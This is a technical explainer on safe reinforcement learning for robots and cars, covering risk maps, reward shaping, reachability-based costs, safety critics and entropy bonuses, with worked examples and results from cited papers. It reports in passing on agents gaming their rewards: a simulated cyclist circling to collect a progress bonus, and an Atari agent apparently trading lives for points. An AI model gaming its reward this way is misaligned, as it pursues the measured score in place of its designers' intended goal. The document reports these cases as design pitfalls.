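Pierson, Vasile and colleagues, in *Dynamic Risk Density for Autonomous Navigation in Cluttered Environments without Object Detection*, add the obstacle's velocity. For an obstacle at x moving with velocity v, the cost at a point q is a bell curve around the obstacle, divided by

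1 + exp(−αv·(q − x))

where α controls how much the motion matters. The divisor is close to 1 in front of the obstacle and large behind it. With α = 2, a bell curve one metre wide and a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second, the cost is 0.32 one metre in front of the pedestrian and 0.04 one metre behind.

Pierson and colleagues tested a version of this cost on an autonomous wheelchair in a busy university corridor. The wheelchair estimated motion from changes in laser scans, without identifying individual people. They found that maps without velocity were either too cautious or prone to collisions, but they give no collision counts. The formula still leaves out the wheelchair's own speed and braking, so it wouldn't distinguish between the two robots at the wall.

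### When attraction and repulsion cancel

A robot that follows the slope of a potential can get stuck where the forces balance. Suppose the goal is directly behind a long wall, 3 metres from the wall's near side. The attraction equals the distance to the goal in metres, and the repulsion follows Khatib's formula with η = 1 and ρ₀ = 2. The robot stops 58 centimetres from the wall, where both forces are about 3.6. If it drifts sideways, the attraction pulls it back, so it stays there even if there is a doorway a few metres along the wall. A stronger repulsion only makes it stop farther from the wall.

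Such a point is a *local minimum*, where the potential is lower than everywhere nearby but higher than at the goal. Khatib acknowledges that local minima occur in cluttered surroundings and suggests combining the field with a slower planner that supplies intermediate goals, such as the doorway.

*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* instead builds the field from harmonic functions. A harmonic function's value at any point is the average of its values on a small circle around that point, so it can't be lower there than everywhere nearby. This rules out local minima in the free space. The method is for known environments and derives the potential over the whole space, so an unexpected obstacle requires recalculating the field.

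Many robots avoid the problem by treating the field as a cost map and searching it for the route with the lowest total cost. A search planner will find the doorway as long as the route through it has a finite cost. A controller that plans only a metre or two ahead can still get stuck.

### Shaping without changing the best policy

A designer may want shaping to speed up learning without changing what the agent eventually learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards allow this. The designer picks any potential function Φ that gives each state a number. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

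F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. If the run ends in a state where Φ is zero, or never ends and Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't change which policy is best.

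Ng and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary. Any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the agent prefer a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. In a well-known failure, a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for progress towards its goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

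Most distance costs break this condition because they are added at every step near the hazard and never subtracted when the agent leaves. Suppose a robot that never slips can take ten steps beside a drop or fourteen steps well away from it, at a cost of 1 per step. Adding 0.5 for each step beside the drop raises the cost of the short route from 10 to 15, so the robot takes the long one, although neither route has any risk. If the designer instead sets Φ to −0.5 beside the drop and uses no discounting, the robot's cost rises by 0.5 when it arrives beside the drop and falls by 0.5 when it leaves, so the total for the short route is still 10.

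If Φ is −10 on the edge and 0 at the bottom of the drop, a robot that falls receives a reward of 10 at that moment. This returns what the robot lost by approaching the edge, so the failure penalty still has to make falling unattractive. If the designer sets Φ to −50 at the bottom and the run ends there, the −50 is never cancelled, which adds 50 to the failure penalty.

A designer may want an added cost to change the best policy. For example, keeping a robot farther from a staircase than its original reward justifies requires a cost that isn't based on a potential, because a potential-based cost can't produce that behaviour in an agent that has finished learning.

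A potential can change the behaviour of a planner with a short horizon, because the term γᴴΦ(s_H) remains uncancelled when the sum stops after H steps. This term acts as a score for the last state the planner reaches. If Φ is very low wherever the car can no longer stop in time, the one-second planner brakes at 60 metres from the pedestrian, because carrying on at 60 mph would end in a low-scoring state and braking would not.

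### Charging twice for the same failure

A distance cost can count the same failures more than once, as adding up risk-map entries along a route does. This happens when the cost is meant to represent later failures that the agent already takes into account by planning far enough ahead.

Suppose the ten-step route has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure per step, and a failure is as bad as 300 wasted steps. The route's expected cost is 9.96 for steps plus 2.99 for failure, a total of 12.9. The safe route costs 14, so the robot should take the short one.

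Now the designer adds a cost to each state on the risky route, equal to the state's risk-map entry. These added costs start at 2.99 and fall to 0.30 before the last step. They raise the expected cost of the route by 16.4, to 29.3, so the robot takes the safe route. In effect, a failure on the sixth step counts once when it happens and once more in each of the six states before it. Over the whole route, the robot behaves as if failures were 6.5 times as bad as they are.

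A distance cost chosen by intuition has the same effect, but the size of the error is harder to see. Such a cost is still worth adding if it represents something the failure cost omits, such as the discomfort of people nearby, or a hazard beyond the planner's horizon. If the designer worries that the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, correcting the slip probability is better. Using the risk map as a potential also avoids counting the same risk twice, because the added costs cancel out.

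### Costs calculated from reachability

Shaping costs can take speed and direction into account if the designer bases them on where the agent is heading. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. It counts both a collision and a loss of stability as failures, since a swerve that misses the obstacle can still put the car into a spin.

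They use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to define a value V that is positive in states from which the car can't be sure of avoiding failure, and zero or negative in all others. (This is the reverse of the sign convention used earlier.) The cost of a state is

- 0 if V is zero or less
- V/ε if V is between 0 and ε
- 1 if V is ε or more

where ε is a small positive number. Of the two robots at the wall, only the one that can no longer stop would pay. A car may pass close to an obstacle at no cost if it has the speed and grip to get past.

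A neural network learned V from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers. The resulting unsafe region stretched farther in front of the obstacle as the car's speed rose from 10 to 15 metres per second. Jiang and colleagues then trained a driving policy in simulation, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a limit on the total shaping cost.

| Training method | Avoided the obstacle | Also reached the target beyond it |
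| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability cost, with a multiplier that also reacts to trends in the cost | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Reachability cost, with an ordinary multiplier | 100 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Cost only for a failure already under way, with the multiplier that reacts to trends | 100 per cent | 70 per cent |

The reachability cost made no difference to collisions, because none occurred without it. It helped the car recover after the swerve without leaving the road or turning too far. These figures come from only ten random seeds, so the gap between 90 and 100 per cent could easily be due to chance.

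On a real car entering the manoeuvre at about 15 metres per second, the policy reached a peak sideways speed of 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24 for a conventional planner and controller. Its peak steering angle was 5 degrees, compared with 11. These results are encouraging, but the two systems differed in much more than their safety costs.

A cost that starts at the edge of the safe set depends on getting that edge right. If the network draws it too close to the obstacle, the agent pays nothing until it is too late. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, charge earlier. Their method, RADPO, changes the reward at each step to

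r − βλV(s′)

where s′ is the next state and V is now the discounted probability of reaching any state with a cost, with a discount factor of 0.9. The weight β is fixed, and λ is a multiplier that adjusts to keep the agent's measured costs near its budget. An older method called intrinsic fear also subtracts a learned estimate of danger from the reward.

Unlike Jiang and colleagues' V, which describes what the best possible driver could avoid, RADPO's V describes what the agent is likely to do. RADPO therefore penalizes an agent that could easily turn away from a hazard but usually doesn't. Its estimate also draws on stored experience from earlier stages of training, so the agent may be penalized for behavior it has already dropped.

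Simsir and colleagues compared RADPO with five other methods on ten simulated tasks, with a budget of 25 for all but one of those methods. On two tasks where the agent drove in a circle between walls, RADPO earned more reward at a lower cost than any other method. It also earned the most reward on two tasks where the agent drove to goals past hazards. Results were mixed on the six running and swimming tasks with a speed limit, and other methods did better on two of them.

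Simsir and colleagues also tested the shaping cost by replacing V with the cost the agent had just incurred, adjusting β to keep the average penalty about the same. A simulated car driving to goals then earned more reward but consistently exceeded its budget, whereas with V its costs stayed close to the budget. For a running robot with a speed limit, V gave the lowest costs but also reduced the reward. They expect prediction to help most when the agent can foresee and avoid a violation, and less when breaking the limit increases the reward.

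RADPO is designed to penalize the same event more than once. Simsir and colleagues prove that the accumulated penalty is at least the discounted number of future steps with a cost and, with their settings, at most 1/(1 − 0.9/0.99) = 11 times that number. A single brief entry into a hazard ten steps ahead counts 6.8 times, but if the agent stays in a hazard permanently, each step counts only once. RADPO therefore weighs isolated entries more heavily than steps in a long stay. The multiplier can correct the overall size of the penalty but not this imbalance.

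The method also needs tuning, since the best β ranged from 0.025 for a swimming robot to 2.4 for a humanoid. When β was too high on one navigation task, the agent failed to learn the task. V does not measure severity, because any cost above zero counts as the same event.

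## Learning the risk map from experience

The calculations so far need transition probabilities, which the designer of a real machine rarely knows exactly. The alternative is to train a network on recorded experience, as RADPO does to get its shaping cost. The network needs examples of failure, but the agent produces fewer of them as it improves.

### Training a safety critic

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the reach probability or future failure cost of a state and action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one from recorded steps. Each record contains a state s, the action a taken there, the next state s′ and the next action a′. If s is a failure state, the estimate Q(s, a) should be 1. Otherwise, training moves it towards

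γ_safe Q(s′, a′)

The last edge tile before the charger has a true reach probability of 0.05, so its estimate settles near 0.05γ_safe. Later updates pass the risk back to the tiles before it.

The discount factor γ_safe is separate from the one for rewards. It limits how far before a failure the risk estimates start to rise, and it also lowers them, as it did for the walker near the drop. With γ_safe = 0.9, the estimate for following the edge from the starting tile is 0.169 instead of 0.226.

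This method only needs labels for whether a state is a failure, for example whether the robot has fallen over or dropped an object, so nobody has to work out which joint angles lead to a fall.

Once the critic is trained, the agent uses it as a filter, discarding any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold and choosing among the rest. This affects which data the critic should learn from. Suppose a tile is completely safe under the current policy, but a quarter of the recorded runs through it come from a beginner that later fell in 40 per cent of them. A critic trained on all the runs would estimate the risk at about 10 per cent. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on runs in which the agent was already using it as a filter.

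A critic can learn to predict failures from a setting where failing does little harm, such as a simulation, and then stay switched on while the agent learns a new task. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a robot hand, this substantially reduced failures on the new tasks. The method depends on the two settings having similar dangers. For example, a critic trained only on a slow robot has no data on how much room a fast one needs to stop.

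### Forgotten catastrophes

Suppose an agent trains on its latest 100,000 steps, which make up 2,000 runs of 50 steps each. While it fails on one run in five, this data contains about 400 failures. When it fails on one run in 1,000, the data contains about two, and at one in 10,000 it usually contains none.

In a table of risk estimates, the entries for states near a hazard stay the same while the agent practises elsewhere. In a neural network, every update can change the estimate for every state, so practice elsewhere can lower the estimated risk near the hazard. The error becomes apparent when a slip takes the agent back there.

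*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the problem with a game in which a player moves left or right on a hill. The reward grows with height, and the player falls if they go past either end. A deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network, soon learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it switched to always moving uphill, which took the player over the edge.

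Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, a danger classifier F. Whenever a run ends in catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it as dangerous and all the earlier ones as safe. The number of states it marks as dangerous is the *fear radius*. The two sets stay in separate stores, and each training batch takes half its examples from each, so the classifier keeps seeing danger however rare it becomes. The agent then learns action values from the target

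r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where Q is now the value of an action and λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty.

Training on equal numbers of examples from each store inflates the classifier's output. If 1 per cent of all recorded states are dangerous, a state that leads to catastrophe 1 per cent of the time gets a score of about 50 per cent. That may be acceptable for a shaping cost, but multiplying the score by a failure cost would give a badly wrong risk map.

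With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary agent its past catastrophes more often didn't help. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a radius of 5 sometimes failed because the pole was already beyond saving five steps before failure. A radius of 20 worked better.

Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three and reduced deaths in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* the agent died about as often as before. The researchers suspect that the agent had found a way to trade lives for points.

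Later methods mostly replaced the classifier with a safety critic, whose estimates can spread back from a failure without a fixed radius. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, still keep unsafe steps in a store of their own. They use the critic's estimate Q to change the reward r:

- (1 − λQ)r, if r is zero or more
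- λQr, if r is negative.

Positive rewards therefore shrink and penalties grow as danger rises. But in a perfectly safe state, where Q is 0, penalties fall to zero, so a robot with a reward of -1 per step would have no reason to prefer ten safe steps to fourteen.

### Three sources of failures

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own failures | They come from the real machine and its real policy | Every example costs a failure, and a good policy produces few |
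| Simulated failures | The designer can generate as many as needed, including in states that a good agent avoids | The estimates inherit the simulator's mistakes |
| Hazards labelled by people | Nothing has to fail | The labels mark where the danger is, not how likely the agent is to reach it |

An agent that starts with no knowledge and is told only when it fails can't avoid failing altogether. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this and aim only to keep the number of failures small. SMBPO looks ahead with learned models of the robot, so some of its failures happen in simulation, but it still needs real experience to train the models.

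*Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems* (Allen, Xiao and Rus, 2023) trains a small network entirely on simulated obstacles. A program puts a simulated car at a random position and speed among random obstacles and tries 32 random sets of controls for two seconds each. From each endpoint the car reaches without a collision, the program tries another 32. The average collision rate over these branches is the label for the starting state. The network learns to predict this label from what the car can sense, including 12 distance readings.

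The resulting map gives the probability that a car steered at random will crash within four seconds. A competent driver would crash less often, so the map doesn't give the reach probability for the actual driver. Its resolution is also limited, because a risk of 0.1 per cent would produce only about one collision in 1,024 simulated futures.

In a simulation using the map, a reckless driver heads straight for a goal and a "guardian" can take over. If the estimated risk exceeds 0.85, the guardian brakes and turns as hard as it can until the estimate falls. The car keeps moving while the guardian calculates, so slow methods react late.

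| Guardian | Time per decision | Runs ending in a collision | Runs reaching the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned risk map | 2.4 ms | 30 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Control barrier functions | 53 ms | 35 per cent | 46 per cent |
| None | 1 ms | 55 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Always brakes | 0.3 ms | 9 per cent | 1 per cent |

The learned map had fewer collisions than the barrier functions, even though only the barrier functions had exact obstacle positions. The last row suggests that some collisions were unavoidable from the start.

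A guardian based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability took 344 milliseconds per decision, and the agent had often hit the obstacle before the guardian could act. The guardian's software could handle only one obstacle, so its collision rate isn't comparable with the others. Weekly and Bayen completed a four-dimensional calculation in 16 milliseconds, which suggests that much of the guardian's delay is now avoidable.

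On new test cases, the network's average error was 3.7 percentage points for this car, 5.5 for a car in mazes and 1.1 for a drone in a cluttered room. That is accurate enough to tell a risk of 85 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but too coarse to tell 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent.

### Labelled hazards and filtering over time

In *Seeing Danger Before Moving*, Ingle and Kim describe a system called EnvGuard. Cameras and sensors fixed around a building detect smoke, heat, water and vibration, and a network trained on labelled examples of hazards estimates the probability y that each patch of floor is unsafe. The robot can learn about a flooded corridor before it gets there.

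Single readings are noisy, so EnvGuard keeps a running belief b for each patch. It updates b in two steps, first allowing for the chance that the hazard has appeared or gone away, and then taking the new reading into account:

b̄ = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)

new b = y b̄ / [y b̄ + (1 − y)(1 − b̄)]

If the belief b is 0.05 and a puff of steam produces a reading of 0.9, b rises to 0.49. It drops back to 0.10 if the next reading is 0.1, but rises to 0.90 if the next reading is 0.9 instead. The belief therefore rises within a few readings when a hazard lasts and soon falls again after a brief disturbance.

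The planner gives each patch a cost of about −ln(1 − b), multiplied by a weight. Unlike the entries of a risk map, these costs can be added along a route without double counting. If hazards on different patches are independent, the unweighted sum is −ln of the probability that the whole route is clear.

In tests with a real rover, filtering reduced the mean squared error of the risk estimates from 0.187 to 0.032 and the false-alarm rate from 0.21 to 0.05. It also increased the delay in detecting a hazard from 0.3 to 1.1 seconds. With filtering, the rover spent 12.8 seconds per run in hazardous areas, compared with 19.8 when it planned with unfiltered estimates and 42.5 when it ignored hazards.

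The extra 0.8-second delay was acceptable for the rover because warnings came about four seconds before it would have reached the hazard. A car at 60 mph would travel another 21 metres during that delay.

Missing data can also make a safe patch look dangerous, because under the published equations the filter's belief for an unobserved patch drifts towards 0.5. At ten updates a second, a patch that was almost certainly safe would pass the warning level of one third about a second after its sensor failed. A designer may want that caution, but it means one broken sensor could close a safe corridor.

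### Reachability when the policy is still changing

A learning agent's reach probability changes with its policy, so it is difficult to tell a dangerous state from one the agent doesn't yet know how to handle. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Ganai, Gong and colleagues, presents RESPO, a method that tries to estimate the risk under the safest possible policy while the agent is still learning.

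An earlier reachability method classed every state as either safe or unsafe, which only makes sense without randomness. RESPO instead learns a probability p from the update

p(s) ← max { 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise, γp(s′) }

Averaging this over the possible next states gives the reach-probability equation with a discount. RESPO then uses p to weight two objectives in each state. Earning reward while keeping future failure cost at zero gets a weight of 1 − p, and minimising failure cost alone gets a weight of p. The agent therefore mostly pursues its task where p is 0.05 and mostly tries to get out of danger where p is 0.9.

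The recursion estimates p for whichever policy is generating the data, so the relative learning rates matter. The policy has to learn faster than p, so that p describes a policy that has already become safer, and p has to learn faster than the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the zero-cost constraint. When the researchers made p learn too fast, it reflected the current, imperfect policy, and when they made it learn too slowly, the multiplier could grow very large before p caught up. Both changes made the agent overcautious and greatly reduced its reward.

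With the right timing, RESPO generally balanced reward and violations better than the other methods in six simulated tasks. In one task, where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, the earlier reachability method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.

*Safe Score Matching*, or SSM (Li, Kim and Herbert, September 2026), addresses a different weakness, which is that most learned policies choose actions from a single bell curve. If a drone flying towards a pillar can pass it on the left or the right, the curve may be centred between the two options, on the pillar. SSM uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in a few small steps and can keep both options available.

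In states that a safety critic classifies as safe, training moves this policy towards higher reward, but only among actions that the critic also classifies as safe. In other states, training moves it towards actions with a smaller worst violation. The critic learns a Hamilton-Jacobi value by the discounted update described earlier, so it estimates a margin instead of a probability. The theory assumes no randomness, and in that respect SSM covers less than RESPO.

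The table gives results for two simulated robots with a speed limit, averaged over five training runs. Violations are the steps in a 1,000-step episode in which the robot exceeds the limit. The methods CAL and ALGD aim for a budget of 25 violations.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: violations | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSM | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
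| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |

RESPO had ten times as much training as the others. Another reachability method, RAC, earned the highest average reward on both tasks, but it broke the limit at almost every step in two of its five cheetah runs.

SSM also had the best main task score on three flying tasks, two with drones and one with a simulated F-16. On one of the drone tasks, where the target path kept approaching the edge of the permitted area, SSM classed fewer states as safe than any other method, and RESPO's safety predictions were better.

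### How a wrong estimate changes the route

The robot can reach its charger in ten risky steps or fourteen safe ones, and the penalty for failure is 100. The true chance of failure on the short route is 1 per cent per step, but the robot's critic estimates it at 0.1 per cent.

| Risk per step | Probability of failure on the short route | Expected cost of the short route | Cost of the long route | Better choice |
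| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 per cent (estimate) | 1.0 per cent | 11.0 | 14 | Short |
| 1 per cent (true) | 9.6 per cent | 19.1 | 14 | Long |

The robot takes the short route expecting to save 3 steps per run, but it fails on nearly one run in ten and loses the equivalent of 5.1 steps per run.

Now suppose the error goes the other way, with a true risk of 0.1 per cent and an estimate of 1 per cent. The robot takes the long route and wastes 3 steps per run. This error does less harm than underestimating the risk, but it can last much longer, because the robot never takes the short route and so never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. A robot that underestimates the risk will fail after about ten runs on average, which gives its critic something to learn from.

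Underestimates of risk affect a planner's choices more than their frequency suggests because the planner selects low-risk options. For example, a planner might choose among 20 equally short routes, each with a true failure probability of 10 per cent, using a critic that estimates each route's risk from 20 runs. Each route has a 12 per cent chance of showing no failures, so there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one route shows none. A planner that picks the lowest estimate will then choose a route whose estimated risk is zero. The estimates are right on average, but the one the planner uses is usually far too low.

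The same effect can occur inside a critic. SSM's critic estimates the lowest predicted violation among all the actions available in a state by checking only a few. On a drone task, Li and colleagues compared checking one action from the policy with taking the best of eight. Taking the best of eight made the drone's final error (the total difference from its target state) about twice as large, and 3 of 500 episodes broke a safety limit, compared with none when checking one action. They suspect that the lowest of several imperfect estimates was too optimistic. Checking small variations around a single action gave a much smaller final error.

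Neural networks also tend to smooth out sudden changes. For a car that starts braking at 60 mph, the true risk of hitting a pedestrian jumps from 0 to 1 when the distance falls below 55 metres. Suppose a network turns this jump into a straight slope from 0 at 60 metres to 1 at 50. It then overestimates the risk at 57 metres (0.3 instead of 0) and underestimates it at 53 metres (0.7 instead of 1). A guardian that waited for an estimate of 0.85 would brake at 51.5 metres, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 15 mph. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would prevent the collision, but the car would brake 4.5 metres earlier than necessary.

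More data from states near the boundary would make the slope steeper. A good policy avoids those states, so the designer may have to start some simulated runs there.

### Pessimistic estimates and their cost

Bharadhwaj and colleagues make their critic overestimate risk deliberately. While training it to fit the recorded outcomes, they also raise its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lower them for actions in the records. If the critic were a table, each update would shift the target for an action by

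α(π/β − 1)

where π is how often the current policy chooses the action in that state, β is how often it appears in the records for that state, and α sets the degree of pessimism. An action that is equally common in both gets no increase. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried gets a large one.

Suppose the robot's policy now takes the short route half the time, but only 5 per cent of its recorded runs did so. With α = 0.01, the estimated probability of failure rises by 0.09, from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The expected cost of the short route becomes about 20, so the robot takes the long one. This pessimism corrects the mistake if the true risk is 1 per cent per step, but if the true risk is 0.1 per cent, the robot loses 3 steps per run.

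The agent rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, which falls as the agent's recent failure rate approaches the permitted limit. If 100 attempts produce no acceptable action, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. In five simulated tasks, this method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, while performing competitively on the tasks.

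Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. Overestimating risk lowers the bound, but a term that depends on how much the policy changed can outweigh this reduction. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permitted policy change of 0.01 (in their measure) and a change in risk of 0.01 in the worst state, that term alone is 14. A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is useless, and the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

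A simpler form of pessimism is to train two critics and use the more cautious estimate. Lee and colleagues do this with safety margins, and Honari and colleagues do it with risk. It helps when the critics' errors differ, but not when neither critic was trained on a failure in the region.

Another option is to add a fixed margin. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error never exceeds ε, every state it places at least ε inside the safe set is safe. For the braking car, if the critic's estimate of the spare distance may be off by 2 metres, that estimate must stay at or above 2 metres. The car might then have to brake at 57 metres instead of 55, or at 59 if the critic underestimates the spare distance by 2 metres. Li and colleagues set the margin to zero in their own experiments. They call learning an accurate safety critic from changing data an open problem, and note that it is hard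 to know when a bound on the critic's error holds.

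## How agents behave near hazards and how to test the map

Errors in a risk map often appear in the agent's movements before they appear in failure counts. For example, a robot may walk along the edge of a drop, take a detour for no clear reason, or stop in the middle of a corridor.

### Two learners beside a cliff

In a standard example, an agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each move carries a penalty of 1. Stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent always moves in the direction it picks, but while it is learning, it picks a random direction on one move in ten so that it tries everything.

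Two common algorithms learn different routes. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each move, they shift this estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′).
- SARSA uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

SARSA is named after the data it uses (state, action, reward, state, action). Its target includes the agent's random moves, which sometimes take it off the cliff, so a tile beside the edge gets a lower value. Q-learning's target leaves out random moves. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that the Q-learning agent walks right above the cliff because that route is best if all its later actions are also the best ones.

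A random move goes over the edge one time in four, so each tile beside the cliff has a 2.5 per cent risk of a fall. An agent that passes ten such tiles falls on 22 per cent of its crossings, at an expected cost of about 22 per crossing. Walking one row farther up takes two extra moves. From there the agent falls only if it makes two consecutive random moves downwards, which happens on about 0.6 per cent of crossings.

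SARSA's route is therefore better while the agent explores, and Q-learning's is better once it stops exploring. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), SARSA also converges to the shortest route if the rate of random moves gradually falls to zero. The textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* gives the example of a robot whose best route passes the top of a staircase, but which should keep away from the stairs while it is still exploring.

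Q-learning ignores only the agent's own random choices. On a slippery floor, both algorithms would learn to allow for slips, because slips affect which state comes next. But a planner whose model contains no slips ignores them, much as Q-learning ignores the agent's random choices. Its risk map is zero right up to the edge, so it has no reason to leave a margin, whatever the cost of failure.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) found that an agent can also learn to keep a margin without SARSA's rule. Its method, G-learning, replaces the highest value among the next actions with a softer average over them. When 10 per cent of moves were random, G-learning avoided the cliff better than a version of SARSA.

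### Why rewarding varied actions creates a margin

Massiani and colleagues offer a general explanation in *Viability of Future Actions*. Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for varying its actions, usually to encourage exploration. The bonus is proportional to the policy's *entropy*, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if it chooses evenly among four actions. The *temperature* α is the reward per unit of entropy.

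Suppose a fence blocks every move that would take the agent off the cliff. A tile beside the fence then has only three available moves, so its entropy is at most ln 3 = 1.10. At a temperature of 4, each step beside the fence loses up to 1.15 of the entropy bonus, slightly more than the cost of a move. Tiles one row farther away also lose a little, because one of their moves leads to the row beside the fence. The bonus therefore acts like a shaping cost that fades with distance from the fence, even though the designer never added one and the floor isn't slippery.

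Massiani and colleagues calculated the best policies for such a fenced cliff, with three cliff tiles in the middle of the bottom row and the target along the right side. As the temperature rose, the most likely path ran farther from the cliff and took longer. When entropy was the only reward, an agent that started on the left headed for the top left corner. It could have had full entropy forever on the target tiles, but it avoided them because the way there led past the cliff.

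They add up entropy over the agent's whole future, because a state can offer many safe actions that mostly lead to states that offer few. They prove that this total never falls as the temperature rises. They use two simulated machines to test whether a higher total protects the agent from disturbances, but they don't prove that it does.

The first was a pendulum that started upright and failed if it leaned 90 degrees or more. Its reward was highest at a lean of 40 degrees, which its motor was too weak to hold. At every temperature it learned to lean towards that angle without going too far to recover, and at higher temperatures it stayed closer to upright. The second was a one-legged hopper that failed if it left a healthy upright posture.

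Both machines trained without noise. In the tests, they always took their most likely action, and the experimenters added random noise to every command. Half-strength noise could be as large as half the machine's maximum command. The table gives the percentage of tests without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 tests each.

| Temperature | Pendulum, half-strength noise | Pendulum, full-strength noise | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, half-strength noise | Hopper, full-strength noise |
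| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 93 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 42 | 100 | 54 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 66 | 96 | 95 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 61 | 89 | 83 | 48 |

The pendulum results are strong evidence that the bonus can produce a useful margin. The hopper results varied widely between training runs. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to hop forward slowly, while others learned to stand still and collect only the reward for staying healthy. Counting only failures would have made standing still look like an excellent policy.

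### Temperature against penalty

Most real hazards have no fence, so a failure penalty has to keep the agent away from them. An agent with an entropy bonus gives even disastrous actions some probability. If an action is worth Δ less than the best one, the agent takes it e^(−Δ/α) times as often, where α is the temperature. For a gap of 20, that is one time in 500 million at a temperature of 1, one in 150 at a temperature of 4 and one in 7 at a temperature of 10.

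A high enough temperature therefore overcomes any fixed penalty, and Massiani and colleagues saw this happen on an unfenced version of the cliff. They also prove that, at any given temperature, some finite penalty makes the most likely action safe in every state where failure is avoidable. A designer can train the agent with the bonus and then deploy a version that always takes its most likely action.

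Ending the run at a failure also helps. The agent then collects no more entropy reward, and this loss adds to the penalty in proportion to the temperature. Many designers lower the temperature towards zero during training, but Massiani and colleagues advise against this if the agent needs to withstand disturbances.

The bonus can also draw an agent towards failure. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a choice between two states. In the good state, a narrow range covering a tenth of the possible actions earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

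The good state requires precise actions, so at a temperature of 1 the entropy term lowers its value by 1.6, to about −0.6. The bad state allows any action, so the entropy term raises its value by 0.7, to about −0.3. SAC, the entropy-based algorithm that Massiani and colleagues also used, learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, used without the entropy bonus, chose the good one.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated four-rotor drone that had to follow a path. SAC learned to fly it in a simplified simulation but always failed in a more realistic one, where PPO succeeded. The researchers suggest that some machines have to pass through states in which only very precise actions work.

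The findings of the two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. In the two-state example, raising the cost of the bad state from 1 to 2 would lower its value to −1.3, giving SAC a reason to choose the good one. The bonus keeps an agent away from danger only if the cost of the irrecoverable states outweighs the freedom they offer. It is better suited to a pendulum that can stay near upright than to a drone that has to fly close to its limits.

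### From symptom to cause

One wrong number can make an agent behave very differently. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) use a grid of three rows and four columns, with a good exit worth 1 and a bad exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. The examples vary only the penalty for each move.

| Cost per move | Best policy |
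| --- | --- |
| More than 1.63 | Head for the nearest exit, which from the start is the bad one |
| 0.09 to 0.42 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and accept some risk |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round, even from the corner next to the bad exit |
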